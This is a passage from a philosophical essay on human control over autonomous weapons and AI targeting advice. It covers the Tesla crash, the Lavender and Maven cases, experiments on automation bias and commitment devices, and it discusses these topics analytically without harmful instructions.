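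*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) offers a more useful view of the case by arranging a person's reasons on a scale according to how closely they govern what a system does. A single turn of the wheel can have several such reasons. The driver's intention to steer right is a near one, her plan to get home is more distant, and her wish to be rested for work tomorrow is more distant still.

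Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car responded well to its driver's near reasons. It had taken over when he wanted it to, and it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car wasn't built to detect that he had stopped paying attention and pull over. They conclude that the car's design left a gap in control, because at times neither the driver nor the car was acting on his wish to avoid a crash.

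The thermostat has the same gap. It responds to Wood's near reason, keeping the office at a certain temperature. But Wood presumably also has a standing wish not to make visitors ill, and nothing in the arrangement responds to that wish after early morning. If the Tesla's driver lacked meaningful control, Wood may have lacked it too.

The thermostat seems harmless partly because there are people in the room. When the colleague starts to shiver, Wood can take him somewhere warmer or lend him the thick sweater, so a person is still responding to the distant reason even though the thermostat isn't. Nobody in D-14 can intervene like this for a bulldozer driver, so the intuition about the office thermostat only weakly supports a conclusion about weapons.

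However, the scale also supports Wood's position. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that people often have distant reasons without any near ones. A bus passenger, for example, plans to be in town by nine but forms no intention about the gears. A delay needn't matter either. In their example, a vehicle on Mars that follows a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late still tracks the intention behind it. The commander who wants D-14 cleared of armour, but has no intention about each shot, is in a similar position to the bus passenger.

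Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry about a standard that counts a system as under control merely because it follows somebody's very general plan, through processes that the person doesn't understand. Wood's competence condition partly answers this worry because it requires the person to understand the system, but it doesn't cover facts that change after release. Suppose the weapon takes off at one o'clock and the tank crews in D-14 surrender at a quarter past. The commander understood the weapon and set sensible limits, but she now watches it destroy the tanks with their crews inside. The strikes carry out her near intention but defeat her distant one, which was to destroy an enemy force, because the crews stopped being one when they surrendered.

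### Giving up the chance to hold fire

The surrender is an extreme case of what happens whenever a person releases a weapon they can't recall. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that human agency lies in the ability to refuse an order. Soldiers have often held their fire when ordered to shoot an enemy, but an autonomous weapon will kill a human target once it has picked one out. Leveringhaus argues that such systems make it impossible to revise a decision to kill, because they remove humans from the point where the weapon releases its payload.

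The chance to refrain matters because killing an enemy soldier can be permissible without being desirable. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI points out that the law of war permits some uses of force but generally doesn't require them. An army may spare a soldier it could lawfully shoot, out of compassion or because fewer deaths will make reconciliation easier. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) also connects meaningful human control with the importance of choice. MacIntosh describes occasions when fire-and-forget weapons can be used ethically, but acknowledges the objection that the moment before the lethal effect is the last chance to reconsider.

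Leveringhaus thinks that a programmer who sends the weapon to find and kill enemy combatants has made the decision to kill, and that the weapon only makes a "micro-choice" among the people who fit the description. He compares this to mortar fire, where a shell kills whoever happens to be where it lands. He and Wood therefore hold similar views on whose decision the killing carries out.

His objection also challenges the assumption that extending a person's will is good. In an army, one person usually plans an attack and another pulls the trigger. If the soldier takes pity on somebody and doesn't fire, he frustrates the commander's will. A weapon that has no pity extends that will more reliably. So the loss that Leveringhaus describes can occur *because* a weapon so reliably does what the deployer decided.

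The case is different when the person who might have relented is the deployer. Will, as used here, includes a person's continuing ability to choose as well as the choice they have made. Releasing the weapon carries out the deployer's choice but leaves them unable to change their mind, at least for that attack.

Wood's best reply is to compare autonomous weapons with ones that armies already use. Nobody can call back a shell from a long-range gun or an anti-tank mine that the enemy is about to drive over, or guide a fire-and-forget missile after launch. If giving up the chance to hold fire were always wrong, using any of these weapons would be wrong. Leveringhaus accepts much of this. He describes NATO's pilots over Kosovo, who flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at a set of coordinates and never saw whom they hit. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats artificial intelligence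 as a further step away from the victim that leaves the moral structure of war essentially unchanged.

These comparisons don't all support Wood equally. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, and its crew knows where it will come down. Not much can happen in that minute to change anyone's mind. The mine is a closer match, because its target is whatever heavy vehicle comes along, perhaps years later, but it is also the least reassuring. Suppose a sapper lays an anti-tank mine, the war ends, and an enemy tank drives over it on the way home. The mine has destroyed the sort of target he laid it for, but he no longer wants that to happen. Leveringhaus makes a similar comparison and adds that an autonomous submarine on the high seas could remain ready to fight long after an armistice, with nobody able to switch it off.

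Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the distance and time between release and impact increase. The mine suggests a more specific rule, that a deployer who can't reconsider should set the weapon to expire before there is much chance they would want to. An hour might be short enough for D-14, and a month would almost certainly be too long.

Another possible reply is to build the refusal into the weapon. According to an essay published by the University of Southern Denmark, this probably wouldn't preserve human agency. If a machine blocks an unlawful order, it has prevented a violation, but the person who gave the order hasn't chosen to obey the law. This seems right when the manufacturer installed the block but wrong when the deployer did, because someone who uploads a list of hospitals the weapon must not attack has herself decided not to attack them. However, she can't upload a list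 of the people she would have spared if she had seen them.

That loss remains even when the limits are excellent, but Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives with autonomous weapons could outweigh it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and challenges all objections that rest on human qualities machines lack, such as compassion. The value of a chance of mercy depends partly on how often soldiers show mercy, but that value doesn't affect whether the strike carries out the deployer's intention.

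### Do deployers really have this control?

The discussion so far has assumed that the deployer is well informed and has time to think. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that such a person is typical. She argues that an AI-enabled weapon is a network of sensors, software and people that shapes what the people in it notice, consider and want, rather than a tool that does nothing until its user instructs it.

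One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, an American army programme that aims to help tank crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The system lists "objects of interest" and a human chooses among them. She expects people in that position to think quickly and automatically, and to trust the machine.

This is a serious problem for humans in the loop, but less obviously one for Wood's account, in which the deployer decides beforehand. A planner who spends an afternoon studying maps of D-14 has more time to think carefully than a gunner with a few seconds and a list. If Schwarz is right about how people think under pressure, her evidence somewhat supports moving the decision out of the firing loop. But planners can be in a hurry too, and they may be working from target lists that other software has produced.

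Her point about machine learning is more damaging. Welsh's description of the policy loop assumes that a weapon mechanically follows rules somebody has defined. A system that has learned from examples follows whatever pattern it found in them, which may not be the one its makers had in mind. Like the program that detected snow, a weapon could pass its tests while responding to something that merely appeared alongside tanks in its training pictures. The deployer would select "tanks" on a screen and think she had made the policy, but the weapon would follow a different rule that nobody knew.

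Wood would rely on several kinds of sensor, strict thresholds and places where mistakes are unlikely. Weather interferes less with radar, sound and ground-vibration readings than with photographs. Limits on where and when the weapon operates also work regardless of what its software has learned. If there are no bulldozers within range, it doesn't matter whether the weapon can recognise one. According to Schwarz, more complex surroundings require more complex software, which is less predictable. Wood advises choosing simpler surroundings. An army can do this in a desert or at sea, but a commander who has to fight in a town may not have the choice.

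Competence is also a lot to ask of a busy officer. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and explosive power, the civilians nearby, whether it can obey the law in that place, whether staff could shut it down at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators have been trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat this list and doubt that commanders will manage all of it just because a procedure requires it.

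Whether a weapon is will-extending can therefore depend on the competence of the officer who deploys it. Without that competence, using the weapon can be little better than blind fire. This does not refute Wood, who never claims that deployers are usually competent.

### The rules that governments are writing

Official rules have moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". Experts from many countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their 2025 draft uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood suggests some governments had come to find the older phrase too political. Under the draft, a weapon's effects should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. These criteria are close to both the competence condition and the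 tracing condition.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback about its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. "Judgment" is a looser word than "control", and a commander could exercise it entirely before launch.

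In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), S. Kate Devitt proposed a way to formalise such advance judgement, based on the advance care directives in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they become unable to say. In an "advance control directive", a commander would work out and record beforehand what an autonomous system may do, so that a human has authorised actions that happen too quickly or too slowly for anyone to follow. The directive would set out the policy loop in writing. But commanders, like patients, can't foresee everything that might change their minds.

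On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged the Secretary-General had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026.

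Activists saw the same decision as a failure. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and ABC News reports that activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

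## When does a machine's advice replace a person's decision?

Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a planner has to choose a place, a time and a kind of target. An officer using a decision support system can wait for the software to propose a target and then approve it. The software can't fire anything, and a human makes every final choice. But Wood argues that such software can do at least as much harm as autonomous weapons, because it lets people stop deciding for themselves.

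### How advice takes over

Armies use software to analyse intelligence because they collect more information than their analysts can read. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that search satellite images, radar, phone calls and social media posts, pick out objects such as tanks, and rank possible courses of action. An analyst might once have started with a photograph and asked what the long building by the river was. Now the software has already labelled it a command post, and although she can still study the photograph, she does so looking for a reason to disagree.

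Wood thinks that much of the harm comes from the analyst seeing the recommendation before she has thought about the matter, because it then frames her later thinking. Confirmation bias leads her to notice what supports the label. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, leads her to give the label too much weight. She also knows that the software has processed far more information than she has, which seems a good reason to trust it over herself. The more she trusts it, the more often she defers, until she is one of the people Wood describes as "cogs in a machine", approving strikes that she hasn't really decided on.

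In Sparrow and Henschke's terms, the officers' team has changed from a centaur, which a person directs, into a minotaur, which a machine directs, though no one changed the rules. The warehouse employer chose to have software direct its workers, but an army that buys decision-support software usually wants its officers to stay in charge.

The same could happen to leaders who use AI when deciding whether to start a war. They would still make the final decision, but Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect them to defer more readily to systems that seem to reason and reflect, even though these systems only imitate reasoning.

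Much of this argument is psychology, which experiments can test. Bad advice makes a more revealing test than good advice, because people who are still judging for themselves should reject more of it. Showing only that people take advice is not enough, since someone who considers good advice and then takes it has made a decision.

### What people do with bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated a drone mission in which a robot gave worthless advice. Participants saw eight images of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one image again without its symbol and said which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Everyone did this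 twelve times without learning whether they had been right. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible.

In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. A machine that only displayed its verdict as text changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid.

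These people had reason to doubt their own answers, so they weren't simply obeying. They had barely seen the images, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them, and people were more likely to change an answer that was wrong. It can be sensible to trust someone with better eyesight when you have only glimpsed something. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, but they had no evidence that it was. In the first, those who changed their decisions about killing people ended up no surer than before, at about 48 out of 100.

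In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied a similar task on a larger scale. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received advice, randomly right or wrong and labeled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

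People who received random advice changed their first answer 23% of the time. This figure includes cases where the adviser agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable with Holbrook's much higher figures. Random advice should contradict about half of all first answers, so if people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answer in almost half of the disagreements.

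Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more likely to follow its advice. They estimated the chance of switching after AI advice at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds switched less. Participants switched more often for a human than for an AI when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, but more often for the AI when it described the adviser as still in training.

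The participants in these two earlier studies were students and members of the public. Professionals might do better at their own tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise helped, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

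Shaw and Nave (2026) provide newer evidence on what they call cognitive surrender. They gave people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, each time with a short explanation.

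In the first study, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, although they opened it on only about half of the puzzles. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Of two further studies, one added a 30-second limit and the other added immediate feedback and a small payment for each right answer. The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Its last column, a difference, roughly measures how much people's own judgement contributed. If people follow the chatbot's right and wrong answers equally often, they are not filtering out its mistakes.

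| Condition in Shaw and Nave's studies | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second study, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third study, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

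The negative figure may be chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit made people less selective. A small difference also doesn't prove that anyone was lazy, because some people may have thought hard about a puzzle and still found the wrong explanation convincing. But payment and feedback more than quadrupled the difference, so many people in the other groups could probably have caught more of the errors.

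Wood is concerned with choices rather than puzzles that have a correct answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that is closer to a choice, because it let people decline to answer. Access to AI advice cut the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 18 points, and raising the stakes didn't reliably change either effect. For an officer looking at a blurred photograph, "I don't know" may be the most important answer, because it usually means not firing.

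### Does it help to judge first?

Wood writes that biases show how much of their will people lose "simply in virtue of the order of communication". If so, people should be safer when they decide before seeing the advice, but most of Holbrook's participants gave way even though they always judged first. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first.

Other experiments have varied the order of judgment and advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes one with trainee teachers, and its title gives the result. The proposed explanation is that someone who has already written down a plan and her reasons can compare the advice with them. The article also warns that she may become attached to her plan and reject advice that would have improved it.

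*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, which wasn't a significant difference. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. These results are good evidence that the AI helped, but weaker evidence of whether clinicians deferred to it, because when advice is mostly good, a doctor who copies it will score about as well as one who weighs it carefully.

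People who form their own judgement before seeing a machine's advice may also give up only part of that judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, the average was 0.51. A pathologist who had estimated 30% and then saw the AI's 50% would typically settle on about 40%. Pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. Settling near the middle can be a sensible way to combine two opinions, but it can also let people avoid asking which one is right.

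Wood is right that the order of advice can matter, but a first judgement seems to protect people mainly when they have some reason to stand by it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study with 27 participants, found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. Holbrook's participants had little reason to be confident. A trainee teacher with a written plan had more, and so would an analyst who had spent an hour on the photograph.

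### Lavender

Laboratory tasks leave out the rank, routine and fear that surround real targeting. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system the Israeli army had used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

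According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were right, and then let its staff adopt Lavender's lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly on the list.

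The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts disagree about whether analysts decided for themselves if each man was a militant, which would determine whether Lavender offloaded anyone's will. If analysts examined the evidence about each man and sometimes concluded that he was not a militant, they were using software to find cases for their own judgement. If they only confirmed his sex, they were still making a judgement that could stop a strike, but they were not deciding whether he was a militant.

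Such officers may also have been following orders about how much to check. Their superiors had accepted the 10% error rate, which raises a separate question about whose will the strikes carried out. Either way, even a conscientious officer has little chance to form his own view with only 20 seconds per person.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, see a danger in commanders deferring even to accurate software. They write that in Gaza, AI reduced decisions that had once taken minutes or hours to seconds. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that commanders learn practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, so those who habitually defer get less practice at it. The people approving a target list could therefore become less able to tell when it is wrong, even as the list becomes more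 accurate. Ringquist and Thompson still think it would be imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced a more recent dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

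The 20 seconds in the Lavender report is how long an officer in Gaza said he spent on a target, while the Maven figure is the average gap between targets. Many people may have been reviewing the Maven targets at once. If 50 officers shared the work around the clock, they could have spent 72 minutes on each target, but two officers would have had less than three minutes. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began. The pace is therefore a reason to ask how carefully people reviewed the targets, but it doesn't show that they deferred to the system.

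One strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

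These explanations are compatible. Suppose the software correctly processed an old image of a building that had since become a school. Palantir could truthfully say that its program had worked, and an analyst who approved the target without checking the image's date would still have deferred to the program. If she had instead studied the outdated image for an hour and reached the same wrong conclusion herself, the strike would still have been a terrible mistake, but not an example of will-offloading.

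The reported warnings matter more for this question than the speed. If someone saw a warning and overruled it, a person made a decision, perhaps a reckless one. If the warning never reached the people who approved the target, or reached them after they had stopped expecting the system to be wrong, Wood's description fits better. It isn't clear from the public reports which of these happened.

### The system or its use?

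Wood anticipates the objection that an intelligence chief who sets the parameters of a targeting program and tells analysts to act on its output seems to do much the same as a commander who sets the parameters of an autonomous weapon. Wood replies that there is "a difference in kind". The commander must think through the whole engagement in advance, including the targets, the bystanders and the limits. With decision support, the machine's output comes first "and only then do humans come into the picture".

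The commander "must" think through the engagement only in the sense that she ought to, and nothing about the weapon guarantees that she will. Suppose mission-planning software recommends a grid square, a time and a confidence threshold, and she accepts all three without reading them. She then releases an off-the-loop weapon whose limits all came from the software. Wood defends this kind of weapon, but the commander has offloaded her will as surely as any analyst.

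Decision support can also come after a decision. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which the company says can automatically notify users when conditions they have set are met. Suppose an officer decides she wants to know whenever more than ten armoured vehicles gather near a certain bridge. The alert gives her information she chose to receive, but it doesn't suggest what to do about the vehicles, and she still has to decide that herself.

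Carrying out a decision differs in kind from supplying one, but this distinction doesn't match the one between weapons and advisory software. Those two technologies differ in tendency. Someone has to give a weapon a place and a target before it is useful, which prompts at least some thought, while a program that produces recommendations works even for a person who hasn't thought at all.

Wood's other statement, that not all decision support offloads the will, is better supported. When they had payment and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, so the same chatbot could leave much of the judgement to its users. But Wood also calls decision support an "archetypal form" of will-offloading because it lets people offload "some element of assessment or judgment". That criterion is too broad, since it would include using a calculator, as well as the borrower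 who accepted a chatbot's figure but still decided whether to take the loan.

Targeting software often leaves officers less to decide. Much of its danger comes from combining a label that people rarely question, such as "militant", with a standing rule that lets officers attack anyone given that label.

It therefore seems better to classify uses than systems. *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood and colleagues, makes a related point about ethics, that we can rarely judge from the system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits usually matter more. Still, it can be reasonable to call a program will-offloading, just as people call a bend in the road dangerous even though careful drivers get round it. If four out of five users accept its wrong answers under ordinary working conditions, the designers can't put all the blame on the users.

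The classification must also allow for degrees. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* describes a spectrum between machine and human reasoning, and the pathologists who moved halfway towards the AI's estimate were somewhere in the middle. The essay adds that a system can steer people towards choices they might not have made independently by controlling the number and variety of their options. For example, an officer who carefully compares three targets may not know that the program left out the option to wait.

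### What might keep the decision with the person

Evidence is mixed on whether people defer less when a machine gives its reasons, as many designers hope. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a chatbot that can elaborate and answer objections sometimes helps people rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also make them rely on it too much when it is wrong. A fluent explanation may reassure people who ought to be worried. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for example, gave a reason for every wrong answer, and people usually accepted the answer.

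Reasons seem to work better when the person has to do something with them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Similarly, an analyst could be required to write down what evidence would show that the long building is not a command post, and then look for it.

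Payment and feedback had a large effect in Shaw and Nave's third study, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The study combined the two, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback is also hardest to get for the decisions where it matters most. A person solving puzzles can learn at once that she was wrong, but an officer may never find out who was in the building. Holbrook's team withheld feedback for this reason.

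Another remedy is to give the human a separate source of information. *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight is plausible when people have independent inputs and may be illusory when they rely on the machine's. This fits the Minab case, if outdated intelligence was the cause. A recent photograph might have stopped the strike, even if having more officers carefully check the old image would not have.

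In *Design for Operator Contestability* (2025), the philosophers Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman propose building such challenges into the system. Wood cites the paper as a possible answer to framing effects. Designers would give operators "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an output. Some undercut the output by showing that its grounds are weak, such as a notice that the photograph is eight months old. Others rebut it with evidence that the conclusion is false, such as new footage of children in the yard. Operators also need the authority and mental capacity to act on what they learn.

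The argument for this design is philosophical rather than experimental, but it addresses weaknesses found in the experiments. Holbrook's participants could check the robot only against a fading memory. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's point about authority matters just as much, because a warning is of little use to an analyst who has only 20 seconds or expects a reprimand for slowing things down.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at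 least two people have separately confirmed it.

Awareness alone is probably a weak protection, given that Holbrook's robot warned everyone it could be wrong. Separate confirmation by two people is more promising, provided they don't simply look at the same screen and trust it for the same reason. The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so an army could use a program like Lavender or Maven without meeting Article 14.

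## Can handing over a decision be an exercise of will?

People sometimes carry out a decision by making sure they can't reverse it, whereas most safeguards against deference try to keep a person deciding until the last moment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. When the singing began, he wanted them to let him go, but they kept rowing.

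Ulysses's crew disobeyed him at the mast to carry out the choice he had made beforehand. Leveringhaus objected that weapons nobody can recall take away the chance to change one's mind, but Ulysses wanted to lose that chance.

A commitment device is an arrangement people make to restrict their later choices so that they keep to a plan. Some devices only make it expensive to give in. Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested one with smokers in the Philippines (*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, 2010). Smokers could open a savings account, pay into it for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% signed up. Smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests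 at 12 months.

The three-point increase is an average that includes the 89% who declined the offer. If the offer made no difference to them, it raised the chance of passing by roughly 27 points among those who signed. The signers had already decided for themselves to stop smoking, and the bank account made it harder for them to go back on that decision.

### The extended will

Heath and Anderson argue in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2010) that much of what looks like strong willpower comes from arranging one's life so as not to need it. A person may decide at noon to wash up straight after dinner, prefer the sofa once dinner is over, and regret that in the morning when the sauce has hardened. She never lost control of herself, since she always did what she wanted at the time. She also knew that waiting would make the job worse, so thinking harder about it probably won't help.

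Changing her surroundings might help a person do what she intends. Someone who means to run before breakfast can put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker. Someone who wastes time online can install a program that blocks the web during hours she has chosen. People also recruit each other, by agreeing to deadlines or by giving a spouse what Heath and Anderson call a "license to nag". Heath and Anderson point out that students procrastinate much more in their first years at college than the general public does, and that this is weak evidence of how the same people work elsewhere. They attribute the difference to students having left behind the parents, routines and familiar desks that used to keep them working. This is plausible, although college also changes much else about a person's life.

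The idea of an extended will builds on *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. Heath and Anderson similarly argue that if blocking a website does for a person what resolve would otherwise do, the block is part of that person's will.

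Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, much as he might defer to another person, but he wrote the entries himself. Clark and Chalmers noted that the address is in the notebook because Otto once accepted it, though they weren't sure whether this was essential. It seems essential for the will, because if a stranger changed the address overnight, Otto would walk to the wrong street just as confidently, but he would be carrying out the stranger's plan.

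Heath and Anderson also discuss supports that people didn't choose for themselves. Television stations used to stop broadcasting around midnight, and British pubs called last orders fairly early, which helped people get to bed. The licensing laws helped a drinker keep his resolution to be home by midnight, but they didn't carry out his will, just as the rain didn't carry out the gardener's will when it watered her beans.

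### Is tying yourself up a kind of willpower?

The philosopher Fabio Paglieri thinks that the idea of an extended will confuses self-control with willpower. In *Ulysses' will* (2012), he counts external constraints as self-control but not as willpower. Vierkant, in *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will* (2014), explains that, on this objection, self-control is an end and willpower is one means of achieving it.

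Suppose someone wants to save a cake for tomorrow. She can lock the fridge and give a friend the key, or she can leave it unlocked and resist the cake. Resisting takes effort, gets easier with practice and lets her change her mind if hungry relatives turn up. Locking the fridge takes a moment, and practising it would be pointless. If what matters is the job something does in a person's mental life, as it was for Otto's notebook, the lock and the effort do different jobs.

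Vierkant accepts this criticism of Heath and Anderson but gives another argument, based on how willpower works, that the will extends beyond the head. He relies on the philosopher Richard Holton, who thinks people resist temptation by refusing to reopen a question. In Vierkant's example, a woman drives to a pub having resolved to stay under the legal alcohol limit. Near the limit, she notices that she hasn't far to drive and that the roads are quiet. If she weighs these reasons, she may well order another drink, so she repeats her original reasons to herself instead.

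Vierkant then borrows a distinction from Pamela Hieronymi. People exercise evaluative control when they form a judgement or intention by considering reasons. They exercise managerial control when they deliberately act to influence their own thinking, such as by writing notes to help them with a puzzle next week. Nobody can make a judgement just by intending to make it. So when the woman in the pub holds firm, she is managing her judgement, holding it in place much as the rope held Ulysses. Vierkant concludes that locking the fridge and resisting the cake are the same kind of control. The will is always "extended", because it works on something separate from the person's reasoning, even when that thing is inside her head.

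The argument depends on Holton's account, and on one reading of it. It also understates how much people lose by binding themselves. Vierkant replies that a friend who holds the key to a locked fridge can be telephoned, but Ulysses had no way to get himself released if the ship began to sink. According to Holton, someone keeping a resolution could still reconsider if something urgent came up. Even so, if ordinary resolve consists partly of stopping oneself from deciding again, giving up a later decision can't by itself be the opposite of exercising one's will.

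These writers use "will" differently from one another and from Wood. Heath and Anderson mean whatever enables people to carry out their plans, including supports such as cupboards and spouses. Paglieri contrasts such supports with willpower, an inner means of resisting temptation. Vierkant means the deliberate management of one's own later judgements. All three accounts concern how a person governs her future self, whereas Wood's concerns how a person's choice produces results through a machine. The web-blocking program involves both, because it carries out the choice its user made at nine o'clock by blocking sites she wants to visit at half past ten.

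Heath and Anderson say that people "offload" self-control onto their surroundings, and they regard this as a normal way of having a will. Their work therefore gives Wood's theory less support than the shared vocabulary suggests, and makes the contrast between extending and offloading less sharp.

### Reasons for deferring

Ulysses knew what he wanted his crew to do, but people also hand over decisions because they don't know what to do and think somebody else will judge better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. On this view, a hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive should obey her guide if he reads the snow better than she does.

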